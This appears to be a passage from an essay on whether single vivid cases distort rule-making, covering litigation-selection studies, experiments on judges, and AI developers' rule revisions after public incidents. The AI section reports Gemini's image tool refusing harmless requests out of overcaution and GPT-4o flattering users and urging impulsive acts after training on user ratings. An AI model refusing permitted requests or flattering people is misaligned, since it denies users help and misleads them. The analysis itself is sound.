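Many researchers have tested Priest and Klein's model by checking whether plaintiffs win half of all trials. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all of them found plaintiffs do not, and cite Theodore Eisenberg's *Testing the Selection Effect* (1990) as one example. This is a weak test, because the model predicts 50 percent only when both sides have equal stakes and estimate the outcome very accurately.

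Joel Waldfogel's 1995 article on trial rates and plaintiff victories compared plaintiffs' win rates where trials are rare and where they are common. As the selection model predicts, the win rate was very close to 50 percent when about one case in ten went to trial, and often far from it when trials were common.

In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller tried to explain why win rates differ from 50 percent. They compared many types of case and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower when defendants had more at stake. This effect was in the predicted direction, but it was small and borderline statistically significant. Most of the other factors they tested, including unequal information and disputes over the amount of damages, helped explain why win rates departed from 50 percent.

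*Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) tests the model outside the American system, using about half a million observations from civil courts in Taiwan, which has fewer lawyers and no general right to demand evidence from the other side before trial. The paper describes its results as "strongly suggestive evidence" for the model, including its fifty-percent prediction. The data did not support the rival prediction based on unequal information.

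These results support the direction of the prediction, but they don't mean that plaintiffs should win about half of trials in practice. Priest and Klein expected real win rates to be near 50 percent because about 1 percent of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99 percent had settled. That would have meant that the two sides could usually predict the result very accurately.

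The inference was wrong because a case can end without a trial or a settlement. The plaintiff may give up, or a judge may dismiss the claim. *The Visible Trial*, a study of federal courts, reports that fewer than 2 percent of civil cases filed from 1980 through 2019 went to trial, although judges took an active part in resolving most claims. In an old study of car insurance claims by H. Laurence Ross, only 4 percent went to trial, but another 32 percent ended with no payment, so 64 percent settled.

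Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated settlement rates of 57.7 and 71.6 percent in two federal districts. Helland and colleagues think even these estimates are probably too high, because court records often do not distinguish a settlement from an abandoned case. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and say it is often 20 percent or lower in other countries.

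Lower settlement rates weaken the prediction considerably. In the earlier example where disputes follow a bell curve, plaintiffs would win 16 percent of cases if every dispute went to trial. With the same trial threshold of 0.20, they would win about 48 percent of trials if estimates were accurate enough to settle 99 percent of disputes, but only about 21 percent if 79 percent of disputes settled. At that lower settlement rate, selection would still favor close cases, but plaintiffs would win far fewer than half of the trials.

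New York comes closer to the conditions Priest and Klein imagined. Among the claims that clients did not abandon, more than 98 percent settled, yet plaintiffs won only 29 percent of the cases that courts decided. Helland and colleagues point out that the wider theory can explain this if defendants had more at stake than plaintiffs, for example because a judgment would hurt their reputations.

That flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Gelbach showed that win rates can disprove Priest and Klein's condition for a trial only in limited circumstances, and Helland, Klerman and Lee reached a similar conclusion about models with unequal information. A win rate does not show whether the cases were close, even if it is near 50 percent or far from it. The direct comparisons of settled and tried cases are therefore much stronger evidence of selection than win rates are.

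Win rates may still be informative when circumstances change. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected workers to bring weaker discrimination suits during recessions, when it is harder to find another job. Plaintiffs' win rate at trial did fall, which Klerman and Lee take as evidence against the no-inferences hypothesis. Gelbach thinks Klerman and Lee are too optimistic about using win rates to measure changes in the law.

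### One rule in 461 appeals

Most of this evidence concerns trials, but doctrine comes mainly from appeals, which are fewer and have gone through further selection. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) traced one doctrine through all the relevant state appeals they could find between 1970 and 2005 in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*.

They chose the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm. Suppose a builder installs windows badly and they let in the rain. The owner can sue for breach of contract, but the rule bars a tort claim (a claim for a wrongful act that does not depend on a contract) for the cost of fixing the windows. A tort claim is possible if the rain ruins the owner's furniture. The usual justification is that builders and owners can decide in their contract who will pay for defects, and they know their business better than a judge does.

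Niblett and colleagues restricted the study to construction because the industry is similar across the country and changed little during the period. For each of the 461 decisions, they recorded whether the court had allowed a tort claim and, if so, its main reason. Courts almost everywhere accepted some exceptions to the rule, such as the one for fraud. They called an exception idiosyncratic if only a few states accepted it or courts within a state disagreed about it.

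| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule and barred the tort claim | 290 | 63 percent |
| Used a generally recognized exception | 114 | 25 percent |
| Used an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12 percent |

Two versions of the rule might be efficient, one with no exceptions and the other with only the generally recognized ones. All exceptions should have become rarer if courts were moving toward the first version, and the idiosyncratic ones should have become rarer if courts were moving toward the second.

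For about 20 years both kinds of exception became less common, but idiosyncratic exceptions increased again in the last decade of the study. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written the article ten years earlier, they would have concluded that courts had agreed on a rule. Instead, courts in different states were giving opposite answers in similar cases. For example, Colorado let property owners bring tort claims against builders, but neighboring Utah did not. There was also more disagreement within courts, where at least one judge dissented in 19 percent of the decisions that used an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9 percent of those that used a generally recognized one.

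This counts against the theories that lawsuits gradually replace inefficient rules with better ones. But the evidence covers only one rule, and 35 years may be too short a test, since New York took 74 years to abandon the rule in *Winterbottom*.

Niblett and colleagues argue that the selection of cases does not explain their result, because they read the law directly from the decisions instead of inferring it from who won. This is a good answer for any single decision but less convincing for the trend, which depends on the share of appeals that used an exception. Suppose a state hears ten appeals a year and uses an exception in two. If the law becomes clear enough that six owners with hopeless claims stop appealing, the share rises from 20 to 50 percent without any change in the rule. The researchers found that changes in the claims plaintiffs chose to make explained part of the later increase.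 The contradictory rulings in different states are stronger evidence that courts had not agreed, because a change in the mix of appeals would not produce them.

If the same rule would suit every state, disagreement between states means that at least some of them did not have the best rule. It does not show that unusual cases were to blame. Niblett and colleagues think sympathy for the plaintiff may explain some of the exceptions, such as the one for people who have no claim under a contract. They give an earlier example from New Jersey, *Santor v. A & M Karagheusian* (1965), in which a man bought a defective carpet from a dealer who then went out of business. The dealer's warranty was worthless and the manufacturer had not given one, but the court let the buyer sue the manufacturer in tort.

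The court may have made an exception to a good rule to help one unlucky buyer, or it may have learned from the case that the rule left many buyers without a remedy. Niblett and colleagues say they do not know whether sympathy or a different view of efficiency moved the judges. It would help to know how often buyers lose their only warranty because a dealer closes, and how many of them the exception helps. Appeal records cannot provide those numbers, because most such buyers never appeal.

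## Experiments on how case facts move judges

Niblett and colleagues could not tell whether sympathy or a view about efficiency had moved the judges in the appeals they studied, because a court record contains only one version of each case. An experimenter can write two versions that differ only in a legally irrelevant fact and randomly assign each judge to one of them. If the two groups' rulings differ by more than chance would explain, that fact probably caused the difference.

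### Six cases with two kinds of party

In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie ran experiments with about 1,800 American and Canadian judges, most of whom served in trial courts. Each judge read a one-page case and ruled on it anonymously, without knowing that another version existed.

In one experiment, judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification card. Half the judges read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen its money. The other half read that he wanted to earn enough to pay for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The forgery was the same in both versions, so the law should cover both or neither. But 60 percent of the judges ruled against him in the cartel version, compared with 44 percent in the daughter version.

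| Case | Judges | What the judges decided | More sympathetic party | Less sympathetic party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged visa | 508 | The act was forgery | Father: 44 percent | Cartel's man: 60 percent |
| Medical marijuana | 138 | The charge should be dropped | Dying accountant: 84 percent | Unemployed 19-year-old: 54 percent |
| Strip search, plaintiff suing alone | 231, including class actions | The jail's policy was unconstitutional | Student protester: 84 percent | Armed robber: 50 percent |
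| Credit card debt | 201 | The debtor need not repay | Visitor to a sick mother: 52 percent | Spring-break vacationer: 32 percent |
| Workplace drug test | 366 | The prosecution could use the evidence | Marijuana user: 44 percent | Heroin user: 55 percent |
| Pollution | 391 | Median punitive damages | Local polluter: $1 million | Out-of-state polluter: $1.5 million |

In the marijuana case, a fictional law protected patients if a doctor "has stated" under oath that the drug would probably help them, and the judges had to decide whether those words covered a statement made after the arrest. Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials treated the accountant and the 19-year-old almost identically, but judges in New York City's criminal court dropped the charge for 81 percent of the accountants and 38 percent of the 19-year-olds. Specializing in criminal cases therefore does not reliably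 keep a judge from being influenced by who the defendant is.

Some of the six results are weaker than others. Wistrich and colleagues concede that a debtor who cares for a sick mother may seem more likely to have meant to repay, which would be relevant to fraud. In the drug-test case, the first group of judges showed no gap, so the researchers made the heroin user more alarming for later groups by adding more of the drug and a list of contacts at a high school. The overall gap of 11 points was only marginally significant.

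Sympathy could also easily affect the rulings in all the cases, because the legal questions were close or the tests vague, and most of the paired parties were extreme opposites. Even so, most judges would probably have ruled the same way on both visa defendants. No judge read about an ordinary defendant, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point gap came from leniency toward the father and how much from severity toward the man working for the cartel.

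The federal judges in the visa experiment also chose a sentence, and in doing so they could properly consider the man's motives. They gave the father shorter sentences, but they also seemed more willing to rule that he had committed no forgery. Only about 100 federal judges took part, so the second difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that sympathy can affect how judges read the law even when they can lawfully act on it in sentencing, a possibility that Shahshahani's model does not include.

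### A reminder of the other people

The strip-search case comes closest to lawmaking because the judge's ruling would apply to every future arrestee, whoever had brought the suit. A city strip-searched everyone who entered its jail, and the plaintiff argued that the policy was unconstitutional for all of them. In one version, the plaintiff was a 19-year-old student arrested at a protest over tuition fees and released the next day. In the other, the plaintiff had attacked a liquor-store clerk with a razor blade.

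Wistrich and colleagues told half the judges that the plaintiff was suing alone and the other half that the plaintiff represented a class. Representing a class lowered the student's success rate from 84 to 65 percent but left the robber's nearly unchanged, at 50 and 51 percent. The researchers suspect that the judges already saw the robber as a typical arrestee, so being reminded of other arrestees made a difference only when the plaintiff was the student, who seemed unlike them.

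This result fits Schauer's view that judges forget about the cases they can't see. It is not conclusive, because a class action makes the other arrestees parties to the suit, so a judge who cared only about doing justice to the people in court would have to consider them too. The result was also only marginally significant (p = 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time).

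Another version of the case produced no such effect. Sixty Ohio appeal judges read about either a robber or a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. The robber won 63 percent of the rulings and the nun 48 percent, but the difference could easily be chance. Wistrich and colleagues thought the politics of the protest might have interfered, so they replaced the nun with the student and gave the new version to Minnesota judges, nearly all of them from trial courts. The change was reasonable, but it leaves little evidence on appeal judges, who make most of the doctrine.

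Appeal judges usually sit in groups, but that may not reduce the effect of these facts. Suppose three judges vote independently, each with the same leanings as the judges in the visa experiment. A majority would rule against the father about 40 percent of the time and against the cartel's man about 65 percent, widening the gap from 16 points for a single judge to 24. Discussion among the judges could narrow it again, but the experiment did not include any.

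### Anchors and a war crimes appeal

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including anchoring and hindsight bias. All five significantly affected the judges' decisions. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two of the errors, but anchoring was not one of them.

One-page cases leave out much of what a judge normally works with, such as opposing briefs and earlier decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges these materials and 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether aiding a war crime requires help aimed specifically at the crime. Some judges read a precedent that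 favored the general, and others read one that went against him. The materials described him either as a hateful, unrepentant nationalist or as a conciliatory man who regretted the bloodshed, a difference that had no bearing on whether he had committed the crime.

In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with 32 judges, the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two generals, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the general's character. Because the experiment included so few judges, the true gap between the generals could be much smaller or larger.

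*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. The gap between the two generals shrank to nine percentage points, with a p-value of 0.06. The new sample included 29 judges from the original American sessions. If the gap among them was still about 45 points, the gap in the other six countries averaged only about five. Judges everywhere tended to uphold the conviction, and 81 percent did so overall, which left less room for other factors to affect their decisions.

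Precedent again had little effect. The strongest precedent was the tribunal's own acquittal in the case on which the researchers had based their materials, with the names changed. The rate of upheld convictions was six percentage points lower with this precedent than with the opposing one, a difference that could be due to chance. Chinese judges, analyzed separately, did respond to precedent.

Anchoring was again easier to find. Before choosing a sentence, the judges saw an example of the answer format that used 10, 25 or 40 years, chosen at random. Changing the example from 10 years to 40 raised the median sentence by about seven years, but the average by only three. This result concerns the effect of numbers, and Sherwin pointed out that most legal rules contain none.

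The clearest failure to find a sympathy effect is in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to adjust the test after seeing results. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered and only weak evidence that the law did. Their later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), adds that judges leaned toward the plaintiff under both a firm rule and a flexible standard.

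About 30 judges read about each kind of party, so this experiment would probably have detected a 45-point gap but would usually have missed a 16-point one. It is therefore evidence against the largest estimate of the sympathy effect, but it provides little evidence about the smaller estimates in *Heart Versus Head*. Together, the experiments suggest that the effect is real in some close cases, varies a great deal between them, and is usually much smaller than 45 points.

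### Verdicts, readings and rules

An irrelevant fact can change a verdict without changing anyone's view of the law, and it can change how a judge reads an existing rule without leading to a new one. These results are therefore not evidence that unusual cases produce bad rules.

| What changes | Example | Where experimenters looked for it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | One debtor escapes a bill that another has to pay | Credit card debt, pollution |
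| The reading of an existing rule | "Forging" covers a pasted visa for one man but not for another | Visa, marijuana, strip search, drug test, war crimes appeal |
| The rule for future cases | A court adopts a new test that later judges must apply | None of the experiments with judges described here |

Even the middle row is less certain than it looks, because the judges' answer to a legal question also decided what happened to the defendant. A judge might have spared the father without forming any view on whether the next pasted visa would be a forgery. Each judge in *Heart Versus Head* saw only one defendant, but an experimenter could test this possibility by asking the same judge to rule on a second, less sympathetic one.

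A judge's reasons can still turn a changed verdict into a changed rule. In their written reasons in the 2016 war crimes experiment, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the general's character. A later court reading such an opinion would see an ordinary interpretation of the law and could not correct for the influence of sympathy. Wistrich and colleagues describe how the order of cases could then matter. If a court reads a statute broadly for a likeable plaintiff, an average plaintiff who comes later wins because of that reading, but might have lost if a disagreeable plaintiff had come first.

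That sequence requires later judges to follow the first decision, and the same line of experiments casts some doubt on whether they would. If precedents influence judges only weakly, a distorted precedent does less damage. Spamann and colleagues doubt the influence of precedent on questions that no earlier decision squarely answers, but they do not think precedent is always weak. American courts have followed the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way.

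### One case and a general principle

An experiment on lay people comes closer to testing Schauer's claim, because it measured support for a general principle instead of a verdict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people online to judge several short stories. For half of them, the last story was about whether to kill one patient and use that patient's organs to save five others, which most people think is wrong. Everyone then rated statements, including one that in matters of life and death you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

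People who had read the transplant story agreed with this principle 0.79 standard deviations less. Among the 67 people who returned about six hours later, the difference was still 0.59 standard deviations. In a second experiment, some participants first rated the principle after the delay, and the story still lowered their support for it. So the change was probably not due only to a wish to seem consistent across answers.

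One case can therefore change a person's view of a general rule for at least a few hours. But the transplant story is a well-known counterexample that exposes a real difficulty with the principle, so agreeing with the principle less may be an improvement, as doubts about the rule in *Winterbottom* were. The participants also had no power to bind anyone, and no group read a representative set of cases for comparison.

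In a direct test of Schauer's claim, people would write a rule after seeing one striking case, one ordinary case, ten random cases, or no cases. Independent graders would then apply every rule to the same large sample of cases and count the mistakes. It would support Schauer if the people who saw one striking case wrote worse rules than those who saw none, and it would support the defenders of the common law if they wrote better ones.

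### What may carry over to AI developers

Anchoring affects both judges and lay people, so it probably also affects the staff who write AI behavior rules, but the size of any effect is much harder to predict. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools in the same experiment. Sympathy was strongly associated with the judges' decisions and the law was not, while for the students it was the other way around. Since law students responded so differently from judges, experiments on judges may be a poor guide to how a company's policy staff would respond.

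The judges' task also differed from that of a developer's staff. The judges had to decide who won, usually choosing between two answers, and they worked alone for an hour at most. A developer's staff can take longer, consult colleagues and choose from many possible wordings. They have no litigant to rescue, but they may feel pressure to show that their company has responded. None of these experiments included people who write rules for AI, so they don't show whether a vivid incident leads such people to write a broader rule, or whether seeing ordinary conversations alongside the incident would narrow the rule again.

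A developer could run the rule-writing test on its own staff. It would ask several groups to revise the same rule after seeing different incidents, then apply each revision to the same random sample of user requests.

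## Case reports of AI rules revised after public incidents

The closest evidence on how people write rules for AI comes from what developers did after particular failures became public and how they explained their actions. Unlike a judge, a developer has no dispute to decide, so it might seem safe from being swayed by a single vivid case.

Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubt this in *The Trouble with Cases* (2010), which extends Schauer's argument from courts to legislatures, regulators and companies. They think the trouble comes from relying on one or a few memorable events, wherever the rule-maker learned of them. For example, other restaurant owners heard about the famous verdict against McDonald's over a hot coffee spill, but not about the similar suits that judges dismissed or the billions of hot drinks that injure nobody. An owner who takes the verdict as typical will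 serve cooler coffee than the real risk justifies. Even an owner who knows the odds may do the same, because customers who have read about the verdict will be quicker to sue. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler across America, though they have no measurements.

They compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. The shadow covers events that resemble the case in the respects that matter, and a rule based on the case should apply to those. The penumbra around it covers events that resemble the case only in part. People overestimate the reach of a case that comes easily to mind, so they extend the rule into the penumbra. For example, the Brady Law, a federal gun control law, is named after a press secretary whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill President Reagan. Gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence, which have little in common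 with that attack.

Legislators may pass a law named after a victim even though they know it is somewhat misdirected, because voters are outraged and expect a response. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that a rule-maker prompted by a famous case is unlikely to adopt a rule that doesn't cover it. An AI developer would likewise have trouble announcing, a week after a tragedy, that it had reviewed its rules and that the same thing could still happen.

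They concede that a rule that is too strict for the average case may still be right if it is the only way to prevent a rare disaster, and this exception matters a great deal for AI. To decide whether such a rule is right, the rule-maker has to know roughly how rare the disaster is and how many ordinary cases the rule will affect, and can't learn either from a single incident.

### Google's pause on images of people

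In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. About three weeks later, Google stopped the tool from making any pictures of people. Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024) that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

The instruction at fault was part of how Google had trained the tool. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Google had not accounted for requests in which a range would be wrong, such as those that name a particular kind of person or historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious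 than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

The second fault may have begun as an overreaction to earlier failures. Previous image generators had produced violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people, and Google had tuned its tool to avoid these. Raghavan does not say that this tuning caused the refusals. But a model that has learned to avoid sensitive pictures could easily come to treat too many requests as sensitive, in which case the correction would have spread into the penumbra.

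Google's pause was much broader than the complaint. It stopped pictures of medieval kings, but also of football players and dog walkers, for which the original tuning made sense. The pause would have been a bad permanent rule, but it is easier to defend as a stopgap, since Google did not yet have a version that could distinguish the two kinds of request and most users only went without a picture. Courts have no equivalent, because a judge can't decline to answer a type of legal question for a few months while working out a better doctrine.

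In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the tool's bias "completely unacceptable" and promised updated product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. Google evidently saw a problem with its process as well as with the wording. Raghavan gave no figures on how often the tool produced inaccurate pictures, which drew the headlines, or how often it refused harmless requests, so outsiders could not tell which fault was more common.

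The pause lasted about six months. Google's *New in Gemini* announced an improved image model, Imagen 3, in August 2024. According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, pictures of people would return first for paying customers who used the tool in English. Google would not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any pictures of children, or gory, violent or sexual scenes. These limits address risks other than historical inaccuracy, the original complaint. They also block some harmless pictures, such as one of a child for a birthday card.

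### A rule that already forbade flattery

OpenAI's best-known failure of 2025 was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the facts, and the rule against it did not need changing. The Model Spec that OpenAI published on April 11, 2025 told its models to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one example, a user asks what the model thinks of a haiku that does not have the traditional number of syllables, and the disapproved answer praises the poem without mentioning the syllable count. The Spec also ruled out white lies, such as assuring a user who has cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive it.

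Two weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version behaved in ways the Spec prohibited. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

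OpenAI scores a model's answers in training using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Spec. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the model became more sycophantic because this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Both signals are the same in each case, so examining them separately would not reveal the problem.

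Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on small groups of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

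Schauer and Zeckhauser worry that a rule-maker will let one striking example outweigh broad evidence. The mistake here was nearly the reverse, since the broad evidence was misleading and a few people's impressions were closer to the truth. Users' ratings are also a selected set of cases, because someone who enjoys being flattered will press thumbs-up and may never connect a bad decision the next week with the conversation that encouraged it. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

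OpenAI listed six improvements afterwards, none of which changed the wording of the rule. Most importantly, problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, said it might let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published specifications, cites the episode as an example of the gap between a model's behavior and its specification.

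Comparing the Model Spec before and after the incident would therefore miss the revision. In a court, the corresponding failure would be an official ignoring a sound precedent, and the remedy would be better supervision. The new release rules could also cause errors. If a few testers' doubts can now stop a launch, mistaken doubts will sometimes make users wait longer for a better model. OpenAI has not said how often this happens. But OpenAI did learn something from the incident that its tests had missed, and it could check that lesson against its own training records, which gives it a better basis for a correction than a court usually has.

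### New rules for teenagers

In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring sued OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported a week later that OpenAI had promised new protections for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, described the company's existing rules. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. The models also directed suicidal users to a crisis line. OpenAI had originally specified one ideal behavior for users of all ages, but later began adding protections for users it knew were under 18. It did not report self-harm cases to the police because it considered such conversations uniquely private.

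OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke the rules many messages later. So at least this fault, like the sycophancy, was a failure to follow the existing rule.

OpenAI still changed its written rules. On September 16, Altman (2025) announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities, whereas three weeks earlier its policy had been not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

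The ban on creative writing, for example, extends into the penumbra. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the model should help an adult who is writing a story that depicts a suicide. Under the teen rule, the model would refuse to help a 17-year-old with the same story for a school assignment, although most teenagers who write such stories are presumably in no danger. Altman wrote that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and that not everyone would agree. If even a few of those young writers are in danger and a refusal makes them safer, the strict rule may be justified, as Schauer and Zeckhauser allow. OpenAI published no estimate of how many are in danger or how many are not.

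Applying different rules by age also burdens some adults. To do it, OpenAI had to build a system that estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it decided to treat doubtful cases as teenagers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system recognizes 90 of them but also mistakes 5 percent of the 900 adults for teenagers. It would then apply the teen rules to 135 people, and 45 of them, or one-third, would be adults. Those adults can prove their age, in some cases with an identity document. Altman called this a worthwhile compromise of adults' privacy.

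On December 18, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. They begin with a commitment to put teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals". Another principle is that the model should not condescend to teenagers or treat them as adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards that guide the model to take "extra care" with subjects such as suicide. This sounds milder than Altman's ban on discussing suicide, though the two may describe the same practice.

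The lawsuit is a plausible cause of these changes, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other possible causes. OpenAI said in August that it had planned to publish more after its next major update but did so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases", which is direct evidence that events affected the announcement's timing. Semafor's *OpenAI announces teen-friendly ChatGPT amid safety concerns* (2025) reported that American regulators were investigating AI companies over child safety. On the day of Altman's post, a new suit against another chatbot company, Character AI, became the third high-profile case alleging that a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide.

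OpenAI's December announcement credits developmental science and outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft. It does not mention the lawsuits. In March 2026, OpenAI gave its rules for users under 18 as an example of a revision prompted by new capabilities and products, rather than by public issues and feedback. This could be true, since a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers needs separate rules. But the lawsuits may also be one reason OpenAI built that version when it did.

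OpenAI had evidence beyond the cases in the news. It was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, and it had measured how often its models responded badly in mental health emergencies. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI could use these measurements to check whether a dangerous kind of answer was becoming rarer, but not to determine how many harmless conversations a stricter rule would prevent.

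OpenAI has since applied the rules more broadly. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published nearly a year after the first lawsuit, describes a separate version of the product with stronger protections and more parental controls. The system automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in this version.

### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. OpenAI staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not alert the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the account's 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then took her own life. On February 21, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban.

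The rule governed how OpenAI's staff responded to users, so it was not strictly a rule for the model's behavior. It raises the same problem, however, because the company wrote a general instruction that applied to many people and then faced one terrible case in which following it had not helped.

OpenAI's August 2025 post said that reviewers might contact the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described public anger that the company was scanning conversations and might report what it found. Six months later, critics complained that OpenAI had reported too little.

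Canadian ministers met with OpenAI on February 24, and two days later the company replied with a letter by O'Leary (2026), a vice president for policy. She wrote that the staff who reviewed the account in June 2025 had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the policy then required. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, she explained, because a person may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and time. Mental health and behavioral experts now helped with difficult cases. She added that OpenAI would report the account under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

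According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working on its criteria with experts "several months ago" and had already changed its protocol over that period. If so, most of the loosening of the criteria came before the shooting, and the incident mainly led OpenAI to explain it. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeated the flexible criteria for the general public.

Other commitments in the letter do seem to come from the incident. The suspect had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, to periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems, and to set up a direct line to the Canadian police. The company's own monitoring had missed the second account, which is a good argument for studying public incidents.

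O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now report the account is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who made this judgment knew what the suspect had done, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer. A fairer test would mix the account with a few hundred others that reviewers had flagged in 2025, remove anything that identified it, and have reviewers apply the new criteria without knowing which account was the suspect's. OpenAI could then count how many of the other accounts they would also report to the police.

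That second number matters because looser criteria will catch more harmless people as well as more dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under strict criteria, they might report 50 accounts, including four of the ten. Under looser criteria, they might report 500, including seven. The police would hear about three more attackers and 447 more people who were not going to hurt anyone. Whether the looser criteria are better depends on what the police do with the reports and how many lives an early visit might save. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate this.

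A simulation by Schauer and Zeckhauser suggests why the company could not easily replace such judgments with precedent. In their model, earlier decisions settle a new case only if it is at least as bad in every respect as one the defendant lost, or no worse in any respect than one the defendant won. If cases differ in only one respect, 100 earlier decisions leave fewer than 2 percent of new cases unsettled. That share rises to over 20 percent with two respects, almost half with three (such as a user's target, means and timing), and nearly all with ten. The decision on a single notorious account can therefore settle very few of the other cases that reviewers face.

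In September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the provincial government the suspect's conversations. Without those conversations, the public can't judge whether the old criteria were too strict, which would call for a new rule, or whether reviewers misapplied them, which would call for better training.

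### A revision that followed no single incident

By contrast, OpenAI did not connect its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec to any scandal. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits comments on the first version, published nine months earlier, along with research and experience running its models. OpenAI had also begun pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and its models' behavior. It said that these people did not yet represent a broad range of views, but that their comments had directly led to some changes.

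The revision placed more weight on intellectual freedom. OpenAI wrote that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model is not causing significant harm, and it tried to list every reason a model should refuse a request. The text OpenAI published that day also gave each instruction a level of authority, to determine what the model should do when two aims conflicted, such as when helping one user would mean harming somebody else.

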